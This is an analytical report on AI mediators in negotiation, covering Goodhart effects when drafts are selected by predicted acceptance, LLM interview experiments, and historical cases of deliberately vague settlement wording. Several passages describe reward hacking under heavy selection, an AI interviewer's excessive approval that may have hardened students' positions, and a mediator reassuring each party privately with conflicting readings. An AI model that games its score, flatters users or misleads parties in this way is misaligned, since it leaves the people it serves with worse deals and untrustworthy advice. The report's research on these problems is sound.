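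A stated criterion can also mislead when it is a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case where reaching an intermediate goal earns even a small reward. The policy that maximises average reward then stays at that goal, because reaching the final one requires a long stretch without reward. Many negotiating positions are also intermediate goals. A union might ask for monthly meetings with management because it wants a say in the shift rota. A settlement that optimises for meetings could give it weekly ones and leave the rota unchanged.

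### Choosing the best of many drafts

The Habermas Machine writes many candidate statements and shows people the ones it predicts they will rank highest. The simplest version of this method is best-of-*n*: generate *n* candidates, score them and keep the top one. When the score is predicted acceptance, the prediction may differ from what the parties would accept, and what they would accept may differ from what serves their interests. Searching through more candidates tends to widen both gaps.

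The first gap produces what *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes as surprise after the decision. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's illustration, in which three options each have a true value of zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with a hundred.

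Choosing the settlement with the best score can increase the error in that score and still improve the settlement, so a disappointing result is not necessarily a harmful one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of an apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the two vary equally, the best-scoring of a hundred drafts will look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average and will actually be about 1.8 better.

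Selection does harm when a rare, bad draft outscores the good ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, and have a true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and is the worst, at 0.4, but a spurious component of the score puts it on top. Treat the three as settlement drafts, with the third resembling (5, 5, 0), and let a system keep the highest-scoring draft it finds:

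| Drafts compared | Chance that the worst kind wins | Average true acceptability of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts gives a better settlement than taking the first draft, but choosing from nineteen gives a slightly worse one. The danger depends on what the drafting model tends to write. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that this method, best-of-*n*, can return only outputs that the model already produces some of the time, so if a model never leaves out protection, selection cannot find a draft without it.

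Experiments with language models show the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models on its preferences, and then used the smaller models' scores to select answers from a pool. The large model's score for the selected answers followed the curve *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far selection has moved the output from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the smaller model used. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, then declines. They chose this formula using results from pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

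More recent work has mostly examined when the decline occurs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four patterns. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the last case, the best policy is not to select at all. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the shortfall from the best possible policy is at least proportional to the scoring error times the square root of the number of drafts, so quadrupling the drafts doubles this minimum shortfall.

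*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that picking the highest-scoring output from a larger pool of candidates can lower quality only if, somewhere near the top of the ranking, higher-scoring outputs are worse. With 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% would barely affect the scoring model's average accuracy, which is what developers usually check.

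Whether quality declines also depends on how the errors are distributed. In Gui and colleagues' model, normally distributed errors of constant size never cause a decline. Heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are more common, eventually bring quality back down to that of a random draft. If the errors are largest on the worst outputs, quality can fall below that level. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the tails are heavy enough, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

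Evidence from real scoring models suggests that comparing dozens of drafts is less risky than the problems above might imply. Gui and colleagues examined public data on five kinds of task with 32 answers to each question. Declines were rare, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate test on maths problems, one scoring model's best pool size dropped from 64 answers to 4 when it was given the answers without the questions. The failure disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format. Missing information therefore does not seem to explain the failure, which limits the comparison with a mediator that cannot see a party's interest.

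These tasks also have answers that a program can check, and the scoring models had learned from judgements of roughly the right thing. An interest that nobody mentions is a harder case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Here *M* is the number of comparisons between pairs of answers that the scoring model learned from, and *K* is how far optimisation may move the system from its starting behaviour. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. For best-of-*n*, *K* is roughly log *n*, so it makes sense to increase the number of drafts only about as fast as the number of relevant comparisons. Each additional comparison also raises the ceiling by less, and going from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 40%.

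A few dozen answers from two parties therefore can't support much selection, unless preferences learned from other people carry over to them. The comparisons must also cover what matters to the parties. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the model that labelled the data also defined true quality, so everything that mattered could show up in the labels. If a mediator asks the armed group only about payments and timetables, more answers won't reveal that it needs guards.

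### When the argument weakens

The ten-unit example depends on diminishing returns, which *When Goodharting is optimal* lists among the factors that determine whether apparent Goodhart behaviour is a mistake. If the settlement were worth *p* + *t* + *g*, every division would be worth 10, including one that left out protection. The value of money is close to linear for a large company, so this mechanism poses little risk to two insurers dividing a claim. But the first unit of safety, housing or time with one's children is worth far more than the tenth, and losing all of any one of these is a disaster.

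An incomplete proxy can lead to the better settlement when serving a measured interest also serves an omitted one. If the monitors who enforce the timetable also protect the fighters, so that two units spent on the timetable provide as much protection as one unit spent on guards, then the proxy's choice of (5, 5, 0) is worth 6.05, compared with 5.85 for (4, 3, 3). Wang and Huang accept that such correlation weakens their result, though some distortion remains as long as any omitted dimension is imperfectly correlated with the measured ones.

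Optimising for a larger payment probably often serves a party's unstated interests too, when money can buy what the party left out. A tenant who didn't mention wanting to stay near a school, for example, can use the extra money to rent nearby. A larger payment is less likely to meet an unstated need for safety or an apology. Past agreements are also a risky guide to which interests go together. Payments and protection may have appeared together because human negotiators insisted on both, and a system that optimises for only one could end that pattern.

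If the United Nations provides three units of protection from its own budget and the government spends the other seven, the mediator gains nothing by cutting the guards. It then chooses the settlement it rejected before, because 4 units for payment and 3 for the timetable is the best division of the seven that passes the group's tests.

Nearly every term of a settlement uses up some of the other side's willingness to concede, even a term that costs no money, such as a sincere apology. A company that has just agreed to apologise may resist conceding more on the payment. Interests that share no resource with the stated terms are therefore probably rare, although a mediator can sometimes arrange for a third party to pay.

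If the group notices that (5, 5, 0) includes no guards, it can refuse to sign and keep its weapons. The result will be a wasted negotiation rather than a bad peace. Noticing such omissions is the parties' best protection. It should work well for a short agreement between people with good lawyers, but less well when the text runs to eighty pages or the missing item won't matter for two years.

Refusal also guarantees the group only the value of its outside option. If the mediator learns from each refusal and tries again with the same objective, it will add guards until the group stops refusing, at about 0.38 units of protection. The settlement is then worth barely more than 5, so the group loses nearly all of the 0.46 it could have gained over staying armed. A weaker party does worse. If staying armed were worth only 4, the group would sign (5, 5, 0) even if it understood what that settlement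 was worth to it.

A system could accept the first draft that meets the stated tests instead of looking for a higher score. In the ten-unit example, this does better on average than maximising the score. If the mediator picked at random among all the divisions that use the full ten units and pass both tests, the settlement would be worth about 5.15 on average, and about three in four such settlements would beat the outside option. Maximising the score under the same criteria always produces a settlement worth 4.47.

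Theoretical work also supports moderate optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart effects, but optimising too hard produces atypical ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves "Goldilocks' law": however little information a proxy carries about the true objective, some proxy with that much information still improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for when to stop optimising that provably avoids the decline. Even so, not every early draft is safe, since a quarter of the random settlements above are worse than no deal.

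A user of the CSIS simulator can stop once all four parties are above their red lines, but the Habermas Machine searches for the statements with the highest predicted endorsement. A company that advertises its acceptance rate has an obvious reason to do the same. The problem can also arise when a mediator drafts only once. Gao and colleagues found that true quality also rose and then fell when they trained a model to maximise the score instead of choosing among its answers. A mediator trained heavily for acceptance could therefore omit the guards from its first draft.

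## How well AI mediators learn what the parties want

If a mediator leaves guards out of a settlement because nobody mentioned protection, the obvious remedy is to ask the parties what they want. Human mediators often interview each side in private before a joint session, and a language model can do the same for very little money. How much this helps depends on why a party didn't mention an interest. The party may be hiding the interest, may be wrong about what the other side would give, or may only develop the interest halfway through the talks.

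### Why stated preferences mislead

Suppose a shop owner wants to buy a web address from a teacher and needs it before a product launch. Getting it this week is worth $1,000 to the shop owner, and hurrying would cost the teacher about $100 in inconvenience. If the shop owner mentions the launch before they agree on a price, the teacher can hold out for more. If the shop owner keeps quiet, the two may never discuss the date and so miss about $900 in joint gains.

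The shop owner bears the whole risk of speaking up and gets only part of the benefit, so silence is often sensible. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give a similar example and add that the seller may also want a quick sale but hide it for fear of looking eager. The incentive to hide information is strongest with price. In a standard economic model of bargaining, it is rational for buyers to understate what the item is worth to them and for sellers to overstate it.

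Other misstatements are honest mistakes. People often assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, which negotiation researchers call the fixed-pie assumption. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, distinguish two errors. In the fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side has the same priorities. Ana makes this error if she assumes that Ben also cares more about the film than the restaurant, and so offers to toss a coin for each. In the incompatibility error, a negotiator sees a conflict on an issue where both sides want the same outcome. The two errors appear to be unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

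The incompatibility error can lead parties to agree on an outcome that neither prefers. For example, a company and its new recruit may both want the job to start in September but compromise on mid-July because each assumes the other would prefer June. Both may think they did well. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on such outcomes. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary of the review, parties who wanted the same outcome on an issue missed it in about one agreement in five. Experimenters generally create the shared preference themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often real parties want the same thing. More information alone would not always help, because, according to Thompson and Hrebec, people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible.

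Preferences can also change during the talks. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and Gimpel argues in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* that merely receiving an offer can create some of the same attachment. A tenant whose prospective landlord keeps offering a flat with a lift begins to think of the lift as already theirs. The tenant may then turn down a cheaper flat without a lift, even though they would have welcomed it an hour earlier.

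In April 2005, 42 students at the University of Karlsruhe bargained over a tenancy with a program that played the landlord. The program's offers always included a lift for one group of students and never did for another. A third group was always offered a balcony, and a fourth never was. A second landlord then gave everyone the same final contract, and the students said how much the monthly rent would have to fall for them to give up each feature.

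| What the landlord offered | Students | Rent cut wanted for losing the lift | Rent cut wanted for losing the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen a feature in every offer wanted significantly more for giving it up. But the groups were tiny. In the balcony groups, the price of the lift also differed by nearly half, which the theory does not predict and Gimpel attributes to chance, based on a test. The only reward was a €50 lottery prize that did not depend on anyone's choices. If the effect is real, it matters particularly for AI mediators, because a system that keeps circulating drafts is constantly making offers and could change the preferences it is meant to serve.

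### An interview after the deal

In 1985, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a way around the secrecy problem, which he called a post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach whatever deal they can. Each then talks confidentially to a neutral expert, who looks for a better deal. The new deal replaces the old one only if every party accepts it.

Yang and Nyarko argue that the parties will be less secretive once the deal is done, even if this is just a second negotiation with a better fallback, because a secret then loses its value as leverage. If the price is fixed at $2,500, the teacher can't use the launch date to raise it, because the shop owner can insist on the agreement they already have. They cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, compared with 94% of winners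 afterwards.

This argument works well for the first deal but less well for the second, because someone still has to divide the $900 that a quick transfer would create. A shop owner who expects the teacher to ask $500 for hurrying has a reason to describe the launch as only mildly urgent.

Yang and Nyarko tested the procedure in January 2026 with 344 American adults, recruited online and paired to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each person read confidential instructions for their role. The pairs bargained by text chat and could make binding offers that included a price and any other terms. Participants earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement.

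For the control pairs, the first agreement was final. For the treatment pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat but not the role instructions, although people could paste in as much of those as they wished. It first asked about the person's situation and goals, then suggested terms they might like. A second GPT-4.1 agent used the two interviews to write a revised agreement. Each person saw the revision beside the original and privately accepted or rejected it.

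Both people accepted in 65 of the 75 pairs, one of the two accepted in nine, and neither did in the last. The 319 participants who had reached an agreement then rated it on a seven-point scale:

| Statement | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
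| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The gain in satisfaction is moderate, a little under half of a standard deviation.

The revised agreements kept the same price in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. They mainly added other terms. Most pairs had first agreed only on a price, without even setting a payment date. Only 12 of the 75 first agreements included any other terms, whereas all 75 proposals did. Typical additions were a closing date, a payment method, a rule about who pays the transfer fees and an assurance about the domain itself.

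### Did the new agreements help both sides?

Yang and Nyarko infer from the acceptance rate that the AI could routinely find agreements that left at least one party better off and neither worse off. This inference has a fair amount of support. Accepting a settlement usually shows only that it looks better than no deal, but here the alternative was a deal that both people had just chosen for themselves, and they lost nothing by refusing the AI's proposal. Ten pairs did not adopt it, so at least some people were reading it.

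Still, the experiment did not measure payoffs. Participants never had to transfer a domain, pay a fee or meet a closing date, so they could not discover that a clause was useless or a nuisance. Their acceptances show that they preferred the longer agreement when they saw it, but there are several reasons they might have done so without gaining anything from it.

The bonus may have influenced which agreement participants chose, because the instructions said it would depend on the whole agreement, "including price and other terms". Someone choosing between "$2,500" and "$2,500 plus six sensible clauses" might well guess that the second would earn a larger bonus, whether or not the clauses were useful to a geography teacher. The treatment group had also read beforehand that the researchers had designed the AI to look for "win-win improvements".

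People sometimes even accept a deal that is worse than no deal. In the experiments in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose a disadvantageous option significantly more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A". They also avoided an advantageous option more often when it was labelled "Impasse". *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes a property negotiation in which the parties would have done best to walk away, and individuals were less likely to do so than teams of two or three. These results suggest that accepting a deal is not reliable evidence of benefiting from it. They apply only partly to the domain sale, because parties who rejected the AI's proposal kept their first agreement. Aversion to impasse, the stronger of the two motives in the labelling experiments, should therefore have had little effect there.

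The satisfaction ratings have a different weakness, which Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. The control pairs were not interviewed. People who spend three minutes explaining what they want and then receive a document that reflects it may feel more satisfied even if the document adds nothing of value. A fairer comparison would include a third group that the AI interviewed but left with their original deal. Without that group, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.74 comes from the terms.

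The clarity result is mildly encouraging, because the AI added several clauses to most agreements and people did not find them harder to understand. But the control group's average rating was already 6.17 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, and an agreement that consists of a single price is easy to rate as clear. Participants' belief that they could carry out the agreement is also rather weak evidence that they could, and only a follow-up would have shown whether they did.

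The interviews suggest that GPT-4.1 readily asked questions but was not selective about topics. When Yang and Nyarko had another model sort the contents of 152 interviews, the most common topic was public recognition or promotion, such as a credit for the seller. It came up in 109 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people with a codable view wanted it. Assurances about ownership and legal title came up in just 19, and 16 of the 18 people with a codable view wanted them. Those 18 may have been unusually worried about title, so other people might not have wanted the same. Learning what someone doesn't want is also useful to a mediator, but the interviews lasted only three minutes, and a good deal of that time evidently went to something most people did not care about.

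Unlike real parties, the participants also had their goals written down in their instructions and could paste them into the chat. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people will disclose interests they know about than of whether an interviewer can bring out interests they have never put into words.

### The older software

Post-settlement settlement had a disappointing record before language models. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, built a program called Negotiation Assistant. Users put numerical values on the issues before they bargained, and the program checked any deal against those values and suggested improvements. By Yang and Nyarko's account, 14 pairs reached this last stage with a deal that left joint gains unused. Six of those pairs reopened their deals, and three improved them.

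With the program, 29 of 68 pairs reached a settlement that exploited the available trade-offs, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email. The program's last stage, which asked pairs to improve a deal they had already made, rarely worked. Having people work out their own priorities before they negotiate, and score each offer against them, seems worthwhile.

A larger body of data comes from Inspire, a web-based system on which two people negotiate the price, delivery, payment and returns terms of a contract for bicycle parts, with 180 possible deals. Users state their preferences first, and if they reach an inefficient deal, the program displays up to five efficient ones that are at least as good for both. In *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, Cray and Kersten (1999) found that 318 of 528 people who reached an agreement had an inefficient one. Only 66 of the 318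 tried to do better, and 40 ended up with an efficient deal, or about one in eight of the 318. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study of the same system in which 21 of 163 pairs improved an inefficient deal, also about one in eight.

People who turned down an improvement that required no sacrifice had not simply ignored the scores, since they were about as likely as the others to rate them very useful. How friendly the other person had seemed made no difference either. People who had made more offers were more likely to continue negotiating. Cray and Kersten interpret this as a sort of momentum, but concede that a hard negotiation might also have left those people less content with the result.

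A better explanation may be that the computed improvement no longer made the deal better for the parties, because the programs calculated it from preferences stated before the bargaining began. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants reported that their preferences had since changed, and Inspire's users could not revise theirs at the final stage. Gimpel cites an analysis of thousands of Inspire negotiations in which about a quarter of negotiators behaved inconsistently with the preferences they had given at the start. Some of that inconsistency is probably due to errors in the original scores. Whether the preferences changed or were scored wrongly, a deal that scores higher can be worse for the parties, and the people who refused it may have been right. Kersten had already questioned in 1998 whether rational negotiators should accept such computed improvements, and suggested that software should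 show users their inconsistencies instead of giving them solutions.

Another explanation is that improving the deal was tedious, because the parties had to reopen a negotiation they thought they had finished.

Yang and Nyarko's system removed both obstacles. After the first deal, it asked people in ordinary language what they wanted, then wrote the new agreement for them, so they only had to accept or reject it. This convenience may have contributed as much as the interview to the jump from one pair in eight to nearly nine in ten. The pairs in the domain sale also had an easier job, because most of their first agreements contained only a price.

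The two success rates measure different things. In the older test, on Inspire, a change counted as an improvement if it scored higher on people's stated preferences, so it could count even when nobody wanted it. In the newer test, the domain sale, any proposal that both people accepted counted, even if it did neither of them any good.

### When the mediator already has the preferences

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested how an AI mediator uses the parties' preferences once it has them. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who claimed to have received the wrong jersey and demanded a refund. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. The sellers divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, their own review and an apology. Some then argued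 without a mediator, some had a mediator running on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and others had an untrained human mediator recruited online.

Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points, so neither had to find out what anybody wanted. The experiment therefore covers only how mediators use preferences they already know.

Even with this head start, the AI did not clearly produce more settlements. The parties failed to agree in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, differences that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.53). The AI did suggest trade-offs more often, at 38% of its opportunities against 7% for the human mediators, one of whom did little more than tell the parties that both would have to compromise. The sellers' messages also became less hostile after the AI stepped in, at least according to another language model that rated their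 emotions.

The evidence on joint gains is marginal. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew with the difference between the two sides' priorities. It did, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). The corresponding result for the sellers' own points was significant (*p* = 0.04). This result is arguably more interesting, because the buyer was a program with fixed preferences and could not benefit from a settlement.

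Before the dispute, each seller assigned points to four issues. A settlement's score for the seller was the sum, over the four issues, of the issue's points multiplied by how well the seller did on it, from 0 to 1. The sellers stated their preferences again after the dispute, and the average rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.58. With four issues, that is about the correlation that would result if every seller swapped their first and second priorities, and also their third and fourth.

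Suppose a seller puts 40 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting a bad review removed, but would swap those scores by the end of the argument. A mediator scored on the original points earns 40 for avoiding the refund and leaving the review up, but only 30 for trading a refund for the review's removal, even though the seller now prefers that trade.

The low correlation may overstate how much people's preferences changed. Anyone asked to divide 100 points twice will give somewhat different answers, and sellers who lost on an issue may have decided afterwards that they never cared much about it. Chance is less likely to explain Gimpel's result, because it should not make students who always got a lift value it more than those who never did. But the cause hardly matters for judging a mediator, because a small gain in a score means little if the same people would not repeat the underlying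 preferences half an hour later.

The scoring also treats walking away as worth zero. That was fair in the experiment, where nobody who walked away got a bonus, but it would be wrong for a real shop. If walking away leaves things as they are, the seller pays no refund and keeps its review of the buyer posted, which is worth 38.9 + 15.7 = 54.6 points to the average seller. If a mediator instead proposes a full refund, the removal of both reviews and an apology from the buyer, the seller gets 30.3 points for the removal of the buyer's review and 15.1 for the apology, for a total of 45.4. The experiment would record this settlement as a gain of about 45 points, but a real seller would be about 9 points worse off than if it had walked away.

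### How accurate is an AI interviewer?

Much of the earlier evidence that language models can mediate comes from onlookers' ratings of messages. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, had GPT-4o and human annotators write interventions for 50 invented disputes, and evaluators rated the model's message as at least as good as the human's in 84% of cases. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, asked 106 people to choose between an AI's intervention and an untrained person's, and 71 preferred the AI's. These ratings are decent evidence that the models write tactful and sensible messages, but a message can be tactful even if its writer has completely misunderstood the recipient's interests.

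*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) comes closer to measuring understanding. In the study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked for eight to ten minutes with a GPT-4o system and 18 with a professional mediator. One part of the system conducted the conversation while another predicted the student's preferences and feelings. The system's typical error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators, and it fell as the conversation went on.

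The AI's lead over professionals is substantial, if the small sample can be trusted, but it is a lead in predicting stated preferences. The predictions were presumably judged against what the students themselves reported, so a system could predict every answer on the questionnaire and still miss whatever a student would have left off it. No negotiation followed, so nobody knows whether the more accurate predictions would have led to a better deal.

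The interview may also have changed what it was supposed to measure. Approval or reassurance appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages, and some students found the AI "too positive". After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. The AI's reassurance could explain the increase, since a student who is told that hating dusting is perfectly reasonable is likely to arrive at the meeting more determined not to do it.

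The link is plausible but unproven, because the two groups differed in more than the amount of praise they got. In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the system to challenge vague answers and ask how the flatmates might see things. The share of approving messages dropped to 16.8%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but the increase in their trust in the mediator was no longer statistically significant. A company that sells AI mediation might be tempted to keep the praise because it may increase users' trust.

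Without an AI interview, parties often get no interview at all. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases. Even a mediocre AI interviewer could therefore be an improvement if it talks to all the parties, including those an excellent mediator would not have time to interview.

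### What interviewing can repair

The fixed-pie assumption should be the easiest problem to fix. A mediator who has asked both the company and the recruit about the start date can easily see that they both said September. Neither party has to guess the other's wishes or trust the other enough to reveal its own. But the mediator has to interview both sides. Bergen and Kraus's system talks to one party at a time, and they accept that it cannot find such trades by itself.

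Confidential interviews can lead parties to hold back less information for strategic reasons, especially once the price is settled, but the proposal may reveal what they said in private. If the revised agreement requires a transfer within 48 hours, the teacher will realise that the shop owner is in a hurry. This does little harm in a single sale, but a supplier who renegotiates with the same customer every year would be wise to say less. Parties also have to trust whoever runs the system to keep their secrets, and a government at war seems unlikely to tell a chatbot its real minimum terms.

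Because parties' preferences can change during a negotiation, Gimpel recommends asking about them again at the end, before proposing any improvement. That would have helped Inspire's users. But he adds that the change may be temporary, in which case the system should wait a good while before suggesting anything. For example, a tenant who has spent the afternoon arguing for a lift may want it badly that day but care much less by the weekend. Asking at the time of the deal and again some time later would at least reveal such a change, although somebody would still have to decide which answer to act on.

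Interests that a party has not thought of are harder to discover. If the armed group knows that disarming is dangerous but failed to mention it, asking what worries it most would probably be enough. If the danger has not occurred to anyone, the interviewer has to raise it, which requires knowing what has gone wrong for other groups. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about such things, which gives them an advantage over a form with four boxes. But people may agree that they want whatever the interviewer suggests. It is somewhat reassuring that most people who discussed public recognition with GPT-4.1 readily turned it down.

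Developers have released considerably stronger models since the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 systems used in these experiments. A newer model would probably ask better questions in three minutes, and might detect when an answer doesn't fit with what the same person said earlier. But it would not have given Yang and Nyarko's control group an interview or made Hale and Gratch's sellers consistent over time. Parties would also still have reasons to keep secrets, and a party that expects the interviewer to infer its lowest price from a few careless remarks may say even less.

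## Vague wording and people who were not asked

An AI mediator that has interviewed every party may find that they want incompatible things. Instead of reporting failure, it can write a sentence that each side reads in its own favour, or get approval from leaders whose followers would have refused. Both settlements are formally acceptable but leave the conflict unresolved.

Diplomats call the deliberate use of vague wording "constructive ambiguity". According to The Royal Gazette, people generally credit the tactic to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

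### "From territories occupied"

In the war of June 1967, Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, a short list of principles for peace. One is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Another is the right of every state to live within "secure and recognised boundaries". The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories".

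The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1967) show delegates announcing incompatible readings of Resolution 242 at the same meeting. Before the vote, India's representative said that the text meant withdrawal from "all the territories" and listed them, allowing only for mutual adjustments. India's vote depended on that understanding. After the vote, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied that the missing adjectives and place names had been left out on purpose, to avoid prejudicing anyone's negotiating position. France's delegate preferred the French version, "des territoires occupés", which he thought left no room for doubt. The French contains the definite article, but the Council voted on the English, as Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes.

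Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the resolution, told the Council that every delegation had its own interpretation and spoke only for itself, and that only the resolution would bind them. He also called the wording clear, which is hard to reconcile with the disagreement in the other speeches.

India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a more explicit draft. France's delegate saw advantages in it but accepted that the Council could not agree on it. So without vague wording, there would probably have been no resolution. Palquest, an encyclopedia of the Palestine question, describes the wording as "vague enough to ensure acceptance by the entire council".

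Lawyers are still arguing about the missing words. In *Resolution 242*, McHugo reports that Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament in 1969 that the omission of "all" was deliberate. McHugo nevertheless rejects the Israeli reading, that Israel need not leave all the territories, partly because the preamble rules out acquiring territory by war. A chapter published by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs defends that reading. The vagueness did achieve something, since both sides accepted the resolution as a basis for talks and the Oslo Accords of the 1990s cite it. But Egypt and Israel settled the future of Sinai only when they wrote a treaty that named it.

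The delay did not hurt both sides equally. Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, argues that the most lasting effect of the ambiguity was to let Israel claim compliance while keeping the land it most valued. A party that already holds what is in dispute loses little by waiting. At the 1967 meeting, Syria's delegate was already reading out press reports of new Israeli settlements on the Golan Heights and in Sinai. Eleven years later, the Sinai settlements nearly wrecked the talks at Camp David.

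### "Any influence they may have"

The Belfast Agreement of 10 April 1998, also called the Good Friday Agreement, was meant to end three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Unionists wanted the region to stay in the United Kingdom, and republicans wanted a united Ireland. Sinn Féin, the main republican party, took part in the talks and had close links to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was still armed. The Ulster Unionist Party did not want to share power with Sinn Féin until the IRA began "decommissioning" its weapons.

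In the final text of the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, all participants confirm their intention "to use any influence they may have, to achieve the decommissioning" of paramilitary arms within two years of the referendums on the agreement.

The Ulster Unionist Party's *Implementing the Agreement* (1999) goes through this clause phrase by phrase. The republican reading below comes from two sources. Leahy's *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning* (2025) is a study of state archives and interviews, and the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* is part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements.

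| Words in the clause | Unionist reading | Republican reading |
|---|---|---|
| "use any influence they may have" | Sinn Féin and the IRA are one movement, so Sinn Féin must deliver the weapons | Sinn Féin is not the IRA and cannot answer for it |
| "within two years" | A finishing date implies a start, and the start should be immediate | Nothing has to happen before power-sharing begins |
| "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement" | Disarmament should keep pace with prisoner releases, which have begun | Disarmament should keep pace with troop withdrawals, police reform and power-sharing |

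Clearer wording was available. The chairmen's draft of 6 April, which the archive CAIN reproduces, does not mention influence. Another draft, the Quill Project's *Decommissioning*, has actual disarmament "beginning as soon as the agreement comes into force". The final text omits that phrase, which would have settled the argument about timing.

The Ulster Unionists got the phrase back in a letter from Prime Minister Tony Blair. On the day of the agreement, he wrote to their leader, David Trimble, that in the government's view decommissioning "should start straight away". Leahy cites an Irish negotiator who thought the letter had no legal standing and contradicted the agreement. An AI mediator could easily repeat this mistake if it explained a draft to each party in private and tried to reassure each one.

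Voters also heard different versions of the disarmament clause. On 5 May, a minister told Parliament that the parties would "use their influence" to achieve disarmament (Hansard, 1998). In a written answer on 21 May, another minister said they would work with the commission to achieve it, but did not mention influence (Hansard, 1998). Large majorities approved the agreement in referendums the next day, but they were voting on the whole text, so the results did not show which reading of the clause they supported.

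The IRA gave up no weapons that year, and Trimble refused to form a government with Sinn Féin. Power-sharing began only in December 1999, and Britain suspended it in February 2000. The two-year deadline passed that May. The Irish Times' *North parties trapped by decommissioning ambiguity* had already described both key parties as trapped by the ambiguity.

According to Leahy, specific promises broke the deadlock. After talks at Weston Park in the summer of 2001, Britain named installations it would demolish if the threat fell, including an army base and several watchtowers. Within days, the IRA proposed a method for putting its weapons beyond use. It began decommissioning in October and finished in 2005.

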